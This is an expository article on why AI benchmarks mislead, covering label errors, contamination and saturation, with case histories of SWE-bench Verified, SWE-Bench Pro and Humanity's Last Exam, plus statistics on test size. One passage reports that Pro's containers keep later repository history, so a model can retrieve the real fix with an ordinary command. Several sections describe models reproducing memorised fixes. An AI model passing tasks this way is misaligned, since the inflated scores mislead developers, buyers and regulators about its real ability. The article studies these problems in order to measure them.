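# Predicting which AI benchmarks will mislead from how they were built

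## How benchmarks are built and three ways they mislead

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to choose between training methods, and buyers and regulators treat them as evidence of what a model can do. Many benchmarks are useful only briefly. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast episode from Epoch AI, a research group that runs and tracks benchmarks, one speaker estimated that most benchmarks saturate within months and the really good ones within a year or two. Other benchmarks mislead less visibly, because the questions were in some models' training data or because the models' ranking on the benchmark has little to do with their ranking on real work.

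Critics often blame these failures on how the benchmark was built. They point to wrong answers in the key, questions copied from websites, a multiple-choice format, inexpert authors, and too few questions. All five features are present at release, so if they cause the failures, a careful reader could identify the bad benchmarks before anyone relies on them. Only testing can show whether this works, and the answer may differ for each combination of feature and failure.

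### From a question to a published score

A benchmark of 400 science questions might include this one: "A sealed steel tank holds air at 27 °C and a pressure of 2 atmospheres. What is the pressure at 127 °C?" Pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature, which goes from 300 to 400 kelvin, so the answer is about 2.67 atmospheres.

The item may have been written by a crowdworker (someone without required expertise, paid per task), a chemist, or a language model prompted for gas-law problems. It may also come from an old exam paper or a homework-help website. A coding benchmark might similarly use a bug report from a public code repository. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 33.6% drew on a single source. New items were written by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused from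 earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, taken from human exams and other existing material in 38.2%, and generated with a language model in 31.2%. So "copied from the web" usually describes only part of a benchmark, and it is useful to know what share of the items was copied.

Next, someone writes the answer key, which a program or a person uses to mark the model's output. Suppose the person writing the key for the tank item forgets to convert to kelvin, multiplies 2 by 127/27, and stores 9.4. Every model that answers correctly will then be marked wrong. A subtler error occurs when the key holds the right number, "2.67", but the marking program compares text and rejects "8/3 atmospheres". Both count as label errors. In coding benchmarks the key is a set of automatic tests, which can also reject a working program.

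The author also picks a format. An item can be open-ended, where the model produces its own answer, or closed-ended, with four options such as 1.5, 2.0, 2.67 and 9.4. With four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. Answers that a program can check are easier to mark, which encourages authors to use them. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some items, 17.1% used a language model as judge, and 13.0% used human raters.

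The same benchmark can yield different scores depending on how it is run. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI varied the prompt wording and sampling settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread within the noise for so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the choice of scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) changed one model's score by up to 11% and another's by up to 15%.

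If the model gets 300 of the 400 items right, its score is 75%. The developer may publish that score in a release announcement, or a leaderboard's maintainer may rerun the benchmark or copy the figure. Epoch AI does both for its public results page. Readers can seldom check a score against one from another source. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 100,000 reported results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

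Some misleading scores have nothing to do with how the benchmark was built. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) documents four unnoticed errors in the software that runs benchmarks, with effects large enough to reorder public leaderboards. None of the errors were in benchmark design, so even a perfect inspection of the benchmark on release day would miss them.

### The features and the failures

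A construction feature is a property of a benchmark that someone could know when it comes out. Five of them matter most in this debate:

- **Label-error rate:** the share of items whose key is wrong or rejects a correct answer. The rate exists from the first day, but nobody knows it until someone solves a sample of the items again, which may not happen for years.
- **Web-copied items:** the share of items whose text was already online before the benchmark existed, often with the answer beside it. SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from public code repositories, is a familiar example.
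- **Narrow format:** closed-ended items, or answers so short that a program can match them.
- **Crowdworker authors,** as against expert-curated items, which people with training in the subject wrote or selected.
- **Small size:** few items, and so a lot of chance in each score.

The first failure is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. It calls a tie well below that ceiling stagnation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of governments, applies "saturated" to any benchmark that no longer differentiates high-scoring models. Under the stricter definition, five models stuck at 31% on a set of very hard problems would be a case of stagnation,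 and a better model could make the benchmark useful for comparing models again.

Contamination means that a model's training data included the benchmark's items, their answers or close variants of them. For example, the training data might contain the tank problem with "steel" changed to "iron". If a developer instead trains a model on thousands of new gas-law problems in the same style, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) classes that as optimising towards a benchmark without its test items. Both can raise the score well above the model's skill on unfamiliar problems.

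Weak criterion validity is the failure that matters most to someone choosing a model. Criterion validity is how well benchmark scores track an outside outcome that people care about, such as how often plant engineers can use a model's pressure calculations unchanged. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes a concurrent form from a predictive one, where the score has to forecast performance in deployment. Construct validity is broader. Bean and colleagues use the term for how well a score supports claims about the ability named in the benchmark's title. Error-free items guarantee neither kind of validity, and Gevers and Daelemans (2026) point out in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that better annotation does not by itself establish criterion validity. Even if someone corrected every answer key in the invented benchmark, its 400 textbook exercises could still be a poor guide to engineering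 work.

### The failures come apart

These failures are distinct, though people often conflate them and treat a benchmark as simply good or "dead". A valid benchmark can saturate because models have mastered the task. If the five best models all score 98% on gas-law problems, and engineers find that the models almost never get such problems wrong, the benchmark has measured what it was meant to but can no longer distinguish between those models. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral for this reason. Scores can also plateau near the maximum while models still have obvious shortcomings. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli described near-perfect scores on many benchmarks at a time when ChatGPT still gave its users wrong answers. Readers can't tell from the plateau alone which of these situations holds.

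Contamination and correct ranking can also coexist. To see how, it helps to have a measure of agreement between two orders. Rank correlation runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (the reverse order). Here are five invented models, with their scores on a benchmark and on an outside task:

| Model | Benchmark score | Rank | Outside task | Rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
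| A | 91% | 1 | 62% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 88% | 2 | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 3 | 55% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 74% | 4 | 31% | 5 | 1 |
| E | 69% | 5 | 40% | 4 | 1 |

The usual formula, Spearman's, is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of models. Here S is 4 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Rank correlations from a handful of models deserve little weight, because even a high one can arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, eight agree with the benchmark at least this well, so a random order would do so one time in fifteen.

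If a tenth of the items leak to all five models and each model gets every leaked item right, a model whose clean score was 90% moves to 91%, and one at 60% moves to 64%. All the scores are too high and the gaps between them shrink by a tenth, but the order stays the same. If the leak reaches only model E and moves it from last place to first, the correlation between the old and new orders is 0 instead of 1.

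*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested whether leaked benchmark items had helped some models more than others. It compared the results of 47 public models on the original items of four benchmarks with their results on paraphrases. A model with the skill should manage both, while one that memorised the wording should do worse on the paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect deliberate contamination, since a model that researchers had trained on the items of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell 17 places on the paraphrases. Still, the 47 models come from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen1.5 generation, and the method would miss contamination if a developer also trained on paraphrases. A correlation across 47 models of very different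 strength is also a weak guide to the top of the table, where three places can matter a lot.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides the opposite case. It covers four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, on 20 benchmarks. After answering a question, some of them went on to write out other items from the same benchmark, with answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K in this way, against 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. With no credit for leaked items, ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. The rank correlation between the two orders works out at -0.8. The adjustment also removes credit for items that ERNIE could have solved without having seen them, so the new order shows how much its lead depended on leaked items but does not settle which model is best. The GSM8K figures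 also make it harder to predict leakage from how a benchmark was built, because the two models' leakage differed a hundredfold on the same benchmark. Much of that difference must lie in how developers handle training data.

### Confounding by age

Suppose someone collects 40 benchmarks, half by crowdworkers and half by experts, and finds that 65% of the crowdworker benchmarks have saturated against 35% of the expert ones. The obvious reading is that expert authors make benchmarks last. Here are the same invented benchmarks, split by age:

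| Authors | Old benchmarks saturated | New benchmarks saturated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 12 of 16 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Experts | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Among benchmarks of the same age, authorship makes no difference to the saturation rate. Crowdworker benchmarks looked worse because most of them are old, and old benchmarks have had more time to saturate. Comparing benchmarks of the same age removes this confounding but leaves only four benchmarks in each of two cells, where a single benchmark changing status would move the rate by 25 percentage points.

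Differences in age make it hard to tell which features of a benchmark affect saturation. Among the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, multilingual ones had saturated less often than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 32.9 months on average against 48.9. Benchmarks with documented flaws had saturated more often than those without, but they were also older, at 51.5 months against 30.9. Older benchmarks may also have more documented flaws because more people have looked for them. Xiao and Cheng had a similar problem with the age of models. They first tried to detect contamination by comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release, but in one collection 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison.

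### Explaining a failure and predicting one

Suppose the invented benchmark has saturated three years after release. A critic solves the items again, finds that 6% of the keys are wrong, notes that crowdworkers wrote them, and publishes an explanation. All of it may be true, but the critic started from a failure and looked for defects, which can be found in almost any benchmark. Bean and colleagues found a weakness in nearly every benchmark they reviewed, and Akhtar and colleagues counted documented quality problems in 40 of their 60. To learn whether a defect predicts failure, someone must also look at the benchmarks that had it and lasted.

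A prediction made at release is harder because it can use only what people knew that day, which rules out label errors found later, and it must name the failure and a date in advance. The fair way to judge the rule behind it is an out-of-sample test, on benchmarks that weren't used to make the rule. Akhtar and colleagues' statistical model accounts for about 88% of the variation in saturation across the 60 benchmarks they fitted it to, but that figure doesn't measure how well the model would do on a new one. Gevers and Daelemans ran an out-of-sample test, though on AI models instead of benchmarks. They fitted their equations on five families of models and then predicted the scores of a sixth.

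GSM8K's problems were written from scratch, so a rule against copied items, applied at release, would not have excluded the benchmark, but the problems still leaked.

Several kinds of evidence can help establish whether construction features predict failure, each with different limits. Histories of retired benchmarks show how a defect causes harm, but give little evidence of how often the same defect is harmless. Statistical theory gives the exact effects of benchmark size, guessing and wrong answer keys, but under assumptions that real benchmarks only roughly meet. Comparisons across many benchmarks can reveal patterns, but a benchmark's age always confounds them. When researchers write a matched set of new items, the drop in a model's score measures its dependence on the old ones, provided the new items are no harder. Experiments that change one feature and hold the rest fixed are the best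 evidence of cause, but usually cover one benchmark at a time. Only correlations with outside outcomes directly test criterion validity, and they depend heavily on which outcome the researchers chose. Checks at release come closest to real prediction, provided someone records the verdict and checks years later whether it held.

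## Histories of retired and discredited benchmarks

GLUE's retirement was the simplest of the well-known ones. A group led by Alex Wang released it in 2018 as nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the tasks came from existing datasets, and in nearly all of them the model had to pick a label. Within about a year, the best models scored above non-expert people. Much the same group then replaced it with SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks chosen partly because models at the time did badly on them. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE in early 2021, less than two years after its release.

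GLUE saturated quickly largely because Google released BERT, a much better way of pretraining language models, six months after GLUE came out. Nobody could have predicted that from the benchmark's design. A sceptic in 2018 could have correctly predicted early saturation from GLUE's narrow format, but format can't explain why GLUE saturated somewhat sooner than SuperGLUE, which was also mostly closed-ended.

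GLUE's creators replaced it because models scored too high for it to remain a useful test. Scores on coding benchmarks have also risen quickly, but those benchmarks have had incorrect answer keys and leaked items as well.

### SWE-bench and the 2024 clean-up

SWE-bench has an unusually full record because OpenAI audited it or its successors three times in two years. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The model gets the issue text and the old code, and must write a change that passes the new tests while the project's existing tests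 still pass.

Two weaknesses were clear from this description. Each task and its fix were in the same public repository. The tests used for grading had also been written by a developer to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's solutions. For 60% of the tasks, only one test went from failing to passing when the fix was applied.

Jimenez and colleagues checked for leakage by comparing tasks from before 2023 with later ones, and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, for example, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer. The researchers called this promising, but the check could easily miss leakage when a model solves fewer than one task in twenty, because there are few successes for leakage to explain.

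The answer-key problem came to light within a year. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass, a model's fix has to raise a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the model never sees.

To find flawed tasks in SWE-bench, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers and had three of them label each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They rated problems with the issue text and the tests from 0 to 3 for severity, and a task failed if any of the three gave a 2 or 3 or flagged another major problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issue text and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed the review. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified,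 and GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, up from 16% on the original set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review had removed impossible tasks and not just shifted the set toward easier ones.

The rejection rate in the announcement was a warning, even if the three-person review looked like a sign of quality. When so many of the source tasks are flawed, even a careful review can miss a lot of them. Suppose that all 1,160 or so rejected tasks really were flawed, and that the review caught 93% of the flawed tasks in the pool. About 88 of the 539 tasks that passed, or 16%, would still be flawed. OpenAI thought the filter had rejected many sound tasks, in which case the pool had fewer flawed tasks to begin with.

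In the announcement, OpenAI also correctly predicted the other weakness. It wrote that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated because the tasks came from public repositories.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame, so it audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts each (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem that an engineer flagged.

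They judged 59.4% of the 138 to be materially flawed. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required some detail of the original fix. One task from the Python code checker pylint needs a new function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, but the tests import it, so a correct solution under any other name crashes. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the original developer had fixed all three together. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

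The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 audited problems, which came from the hard end of the benchmark, though people have quoted it as if it described all 500. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16.4% of the benchmark, since nobody audited the other 362. If the 138 were all the problems that o3 couldn't solve reliably, the true rate of over-strict tests is probably not far above 16.4%, because o3 could hardly keep passing tests that reject correct work unless it remembered the original fix. The audit gives almost no information about tests that are too lenient, because models pass them and they rarely turn up in a sample of failures.

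Even the minimum error rate is higher than people had assumed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a rate of 5–10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The errors also affect how to interpret the plateau. If nobody could pass the 82 flawed problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models were within three points of it. A reader who took the ceiling to be 100% would have thought progress had stalled, but the benchmark was saturated under the stricter definition that Akhtar and colleagues use.

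OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks despite flaws that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible to get past. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the top score had risen over the previous six months. OpenAI didn't show that memory explains all 31, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.

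The benchmark had these flaws from the start. They did little harm in 2024, when GPT-4o failed two thirds of the tasks, mostly through its own mistakes. They mattered more as models solved more of the sound tasks. When a benchmark will stop being useful therefore depends on both its label-error rate and how close the best scores are to the ceiling that the errors impose.

### Probing for leaked fixes

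OpenAI also cited leakage as a reason for retiring Verified. Its researchers had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to elicit anything they had memorized. All three models reproduced fixes or issue text for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the issue and the exact change to a Django username check. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the stored fix during the questioning and could have given the answer away, so OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for this. The company published examples but no overall rate.

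For *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues had human experts show each model a task's identifier and a little of the issue, then reveal the rest piece by piece, noting when the model mentioned a specific detail it hadn't been shown. More than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage for every model, and for more than 18% the model could recall parts of the fix or the tests.

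The weaker kinds of recall need a baseline, because a model that knows Django well can guess which file a bug is in. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a probe by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark, so much of what looks like recall may be good guessing. The same paper cites a simpler leak, which anyone could have found in 2023 by reading the items. Aleithan and colleagues checked successful SWE-bench patches by hand and found that the issue text or comments contained the solution in 32.67% of cases.

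Whether memory raises scores is a separate question, and Chen and colleagues tested it by disguising the code. They reworded the issues, gave new names to the project's files, classes and functions, shuffled the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it behaved the same way. Then they ran the models again:

| Model | Original tasks | Issue reworded | Names changed | All changes |
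|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, dropped by 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks that Chen and colleagues had picked for strong signs of leakage.

Rewording the issue made almost no difference to scores, but giving the code new names lowered the score of every model in the table by at least six points. The paraphrase test that Xiao and Cheng used on other benchmarks would therefore have detected almost nothing here.

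The disguise might lower scores just by making the tasks harder. To test this, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.27% of them, or 19 tasks, both with and without it. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a drop in proportion to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks. Some of the drop on Verified may come from leaked fixes, and some from knowing Django's layout from years of public code, which is also useful to a programmer who works on Django.

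A reader in 2023 could have predicted leakage from the source of the items, and OpenAI more or less did so in 2024. But the source wasn't enough to predict when leakage would occur or how extensive it would be. On the same public tasks, Jimenez and colleagues found almost no sign of leakage in 2023, while in 2026 OpenAI found it in every model it probed.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI, a supplier of data to AI developers, had designed with the earlier problems in mind. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories. Of these, 731 tasks from 11 repositories are public, 858 from 12 other repositories are private, and 276 come from the code of 18 startups. Every reference solution changes at least 10 lines, and the average one changes 107 lines across four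 files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks needed changes to only one or two lines.

Deng and colleagues designed Pro to address each known weakness. To limit leakage, they took public code only from projects under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. To address narrow tests, people wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where it mattered, the function and class names that the tests expected. People also reviewed the tests and removed those that were irrelevant or too broad. On paper, Pro was better built than Verified in almost every respect.

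Scores on the public part then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The low starting point is partly due to the set-up, since the best model in Deng and colleagues' table scores 43.6% when given the full requirements. Even so, scores rose fast enough to make OpenAI examine the tasks.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed those twice. In one review, AI agents explored each task's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final call. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the withdrawal came in July, only five months after the recommendation.

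It's tempting to line up 59.4%, 16% and 30% and conclude something about which benchmark is worse. The audits were too different for that:

| | Verified, February 2026 | Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where reviewers looked | 138 problems that o3 often failed | 286 tasks that a filter flagged out of 731 |
| Engineers per problem | at least 6 | 5 |
| Lenient tests a category of their own | No | Yes |
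| Flawed share of what they reviewed | 59.4% | 70% (agents) or 87% (engineers) |
| Flawed share of the whole set | at least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The row about lenient tests matters most. The engineers chose low test coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of Pro, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the Pro figures drop to 24.7% and 23.3%, which are still higher than Verified's 16.4%. However, both audits give only minimums, because nobody reviewed the other 362 problems in Verified or the 445 tasks in Pro that passed the filter.

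If no model could honestly pass the tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts, the highest honest score on Pro would be around 75–77%. The best model scored 80.3%, which is roughly 26 to 37 tasks more. Perhaps the reviewers were too harsh on some tasks, or the model guessed the missing requirements well. It may also have looked up some of the fixes. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) documents that Pro's public containers, the packaged environments in which a model works, can still hold the project's later history. A model can then find the real fix with an ordinary command, without having seen it in training. Epoch AI deletes that later history in its own runs of Verified.

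In February, OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. By April, Ganhotra notes, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 included a footnote about evidence of memorisation on Pro. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens Verified, Pro and a multilingual version for memorised problems and excludes the flagged ones from its headline scores. The licences may have slowed leakage, but they didn't prevent it.

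The features that Pro shared with its predecessors, public code and second-hand tests, correctly indicated how it would fail, while the human review was misleading. At least one critic warned of the problems the day after OpenAI recommended Pro, in an audit of 100 random tasks that reported that many tests barely checked the requested feature and urged people not to switch. This was close to a real prediction, though it came from reading the tasks rather than from a list of the benchmark's features.

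OpenAI now wants purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) moves in that direction by relying on grading criteria from open-source maintainers, but it came out in October and has hardly any history yet.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contained wrong answers even though experts wrote its questions. The questions were collected from nearly 1,000 experts, with a prize pool of $500,000. The final set has 2,500 items, only 24% of them multiple-choice. Someone checking it at release for copied items, crowdworker authors, a narrow format or small size would have found few problems.

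FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, used human experts and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. About 29% had answers that published research contradicts, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, later ran its own check and got 18%, but neither figure covers the whole exam.

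The most likely cause was visible at release, though it isn't one of the usual five features. The organisers kept a question only if leading models failed it, and a model is nearly always marked wrong when the stored answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong stored answers, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, along with all 50 bad ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. Models that could solve only 40% of the sound questions would have raised it to 8%, so filtering with stronger models leaves a higher share of bad questions. Careful review afterwards could correct this, but The Decoder reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, and the rules didn't require a full check of the answer.

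The same arithmetic explains why the February audit of Verified found so many flaws in the 138 problems it reviewed. The auditors selected problems that models had failed, as the other group did when building its benchmark.

FutureHouse later released a smaller, vetted set of the biology and chemistry questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 items, using outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models, and a final decision by their own experts. They passed 668 items (27%) unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. The share of original answers that were right could be higher than 27%, because some revisions changed only the written explanation, which isn't scored, and "uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise to decide.

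On the corrected text-only questions, the seven models in their main results gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points. The order of the models didn't change, apart from separating two that had been tied:

| Model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
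| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

GPT-5.2 went from third place to first on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer. AI models helped with the corrections, which could have shifted some new answers towards those that models tend to produce, and so inflated the gains.

Humanity's Last Exam stayed in use despite its bad answer key. Zhai and colleagues still described it as widely adopted in February 2026, well after the FutureHouse audit. It correctly showed which of these seven models was ahead, but its scores were off by around ten points as a measure of how much of the exam a model could answer. The errors also did less damage here than in Verified because the best model still scored near 40%, far from any ceiling.

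Verified itself hasn't disappeared either. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" and continues to host its results.

### Why failures get written up

All of these benchmarks became case histories because they were famous. OpenAI paid at least six engineers to review each of 138 problems because companies were quoting SWE-bench Verified scores in their launch posts. Nobody reviews a benchmark with thirty users that closely. When an obscure benchmark has errors in its answer key, people stop running it or never start, and nobody records whether it failed or held up.

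It is hard to learn from case histories which features are dangerous, because critics prefer to write about failures with a clear cause. Suppose that 120 of 200 benchmarks copied their items from the web and 80 didn't. If copying makes no difference and a fifth of each group fails, 24 of the copied ones and 16 of the others will fail. If critics then write up all 24 of the first group but only 6 of the second, 80% of the 30 published histories will involve copied items. The histories will also leave out the 96 benchmarks that copied their items and didn't fail.

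People discuss, copy and repost popular benchmarks, which gives the items more chances to end up in training data. Developers also have more reason to raise their scores on these benchmarks. Some of the apparent effects of how SWE-bench was built may therefore come from its wide use.

Auditors also tend to start from items that models fail, so they find over-strict tests and wrong keys but miss lenient tests. They tend to investigate after scores behave oddly, as OpenAI did with both Verified and Pro. A benchmark with the same error rate and a smooth score curve may never be audited. Humanity's Last Exam is useful because people checked it while it was still in good standing, but it is one case.

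Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, either. In 2024 OpenAI published every label its 93 developers had assigned, but Ganhotra notes that it published the findings of the two 2026 audits without the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, nobody else can remove the broken tasks and check whether the ranking of models changes, to see how much harm the flaws did.

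## What statistics predicts from test size, wrong answer keys and guessing

Case histories can't isolate how much harm a single defect does, but we can calculate it for three of the features. The number of items determines how much each score varies by chance. Wrong answer keys and lucky guesses shift scores by amounts that depend on the key's error rate and the number of answer options. The simplest calculation assumes that models' mistakes are unrelated to mistakes in the key, but they are often related.

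### How many items it takes to separate two models

Suppose a benchmark holds n questions picked at random from all questions of a certain kind, and a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly. The model scores 1 on each item with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the variance for one item is p(1 − p). The benchmark score is the average of n independent items, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Its standard error, the typical distance between the score and p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model at 90% on the invented 400-item science benchmark, the standard error is √(0.09/400), or 1.5 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here 2.9 points, contains p about 95% of the time.

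Two models' scores both vary by chance, and for independent samples the variances of the scores add. For models at 90% and 88%, the per-item variances sum to 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, so the standard error of the difference on n items is √(0.1956/n). A 2-point gap equals 1.96 standard errors when n is 1.96² × 0.1956 / 0.02², or about 1,880 items. To reach 1.96 standard errors, the gap would have to be about 3.9 points on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified and 6.2 points on the 198 items of GPQA-Diamond.

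Even with 1,880 items, a true 2-point gap would go undetected about half the time, because the observed gap would be smaller than 2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the chance of detecting the gap to 80%. Comparing the same two models would then require about 3,840 items.

These figures apply to models that answered different questions. Usually both models answer the same ones, and comparing their results item by item can reduce the margin of error. Suppose that on a 500-item benchmark both models get 420 items right and 30 wrong, the better model alone gets another 30 right, and the other model alone gets 20. The scores are still 90% and 88%, but the 450 matching results cancel out, so only the 50 disagreements add random error to the difference, typically about √50, or 7 items. The margin of error drops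 from 3.9 points to 2.8, and it takes about 960 items to separate the models instead of 1,880. For two versions of one model with the same 2-point gap but disagreements on only 4% of items, it would take about 380.

The invented example is typical of real benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the difference is close to one model's own p(1 − p), about half of what the independent formula implies. In Miller's worked example, which also compares models item by item, detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, so Miller suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. Item-by-item comparison requires both models' results on every item, but many leaderboards list only one score per model.

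Some of the random variation in scores also comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Developers can reduce this by averaging several answers per question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% need a gap of 11 points for a single run to be convincing. Comparing their results question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A small benchmark can therefore separate models better than its size suggests, though averaging answers doesn't remove the variation that comes from which questions the author happened to write.

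Size matters more as models approach the ceiling. With independent samples, it takes about 96 items to show that a model has cut its error rate from 20% to 10%, but more than 1,100 to show a cut from 2% to 1%. Size alone therefore predicts part of saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues use a saturation index built on standard errors that depend on test size. Small benchmarks also tend to stagnate, because they produce ties at any score level. But size doesn't predict when models will reach the ceiling or whether the items will leak. Random error in the scores also lowers criterion validity by weakening their correlation with any outside outcome. Adding more gas-law exercises would reduce that error without making the exercises any more like an engineer's work.

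### Items that share a source

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. If ten questions concern one passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so the score is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent questions. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading benchmark with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which makes DROP about as precise as 1,000 independent questions.

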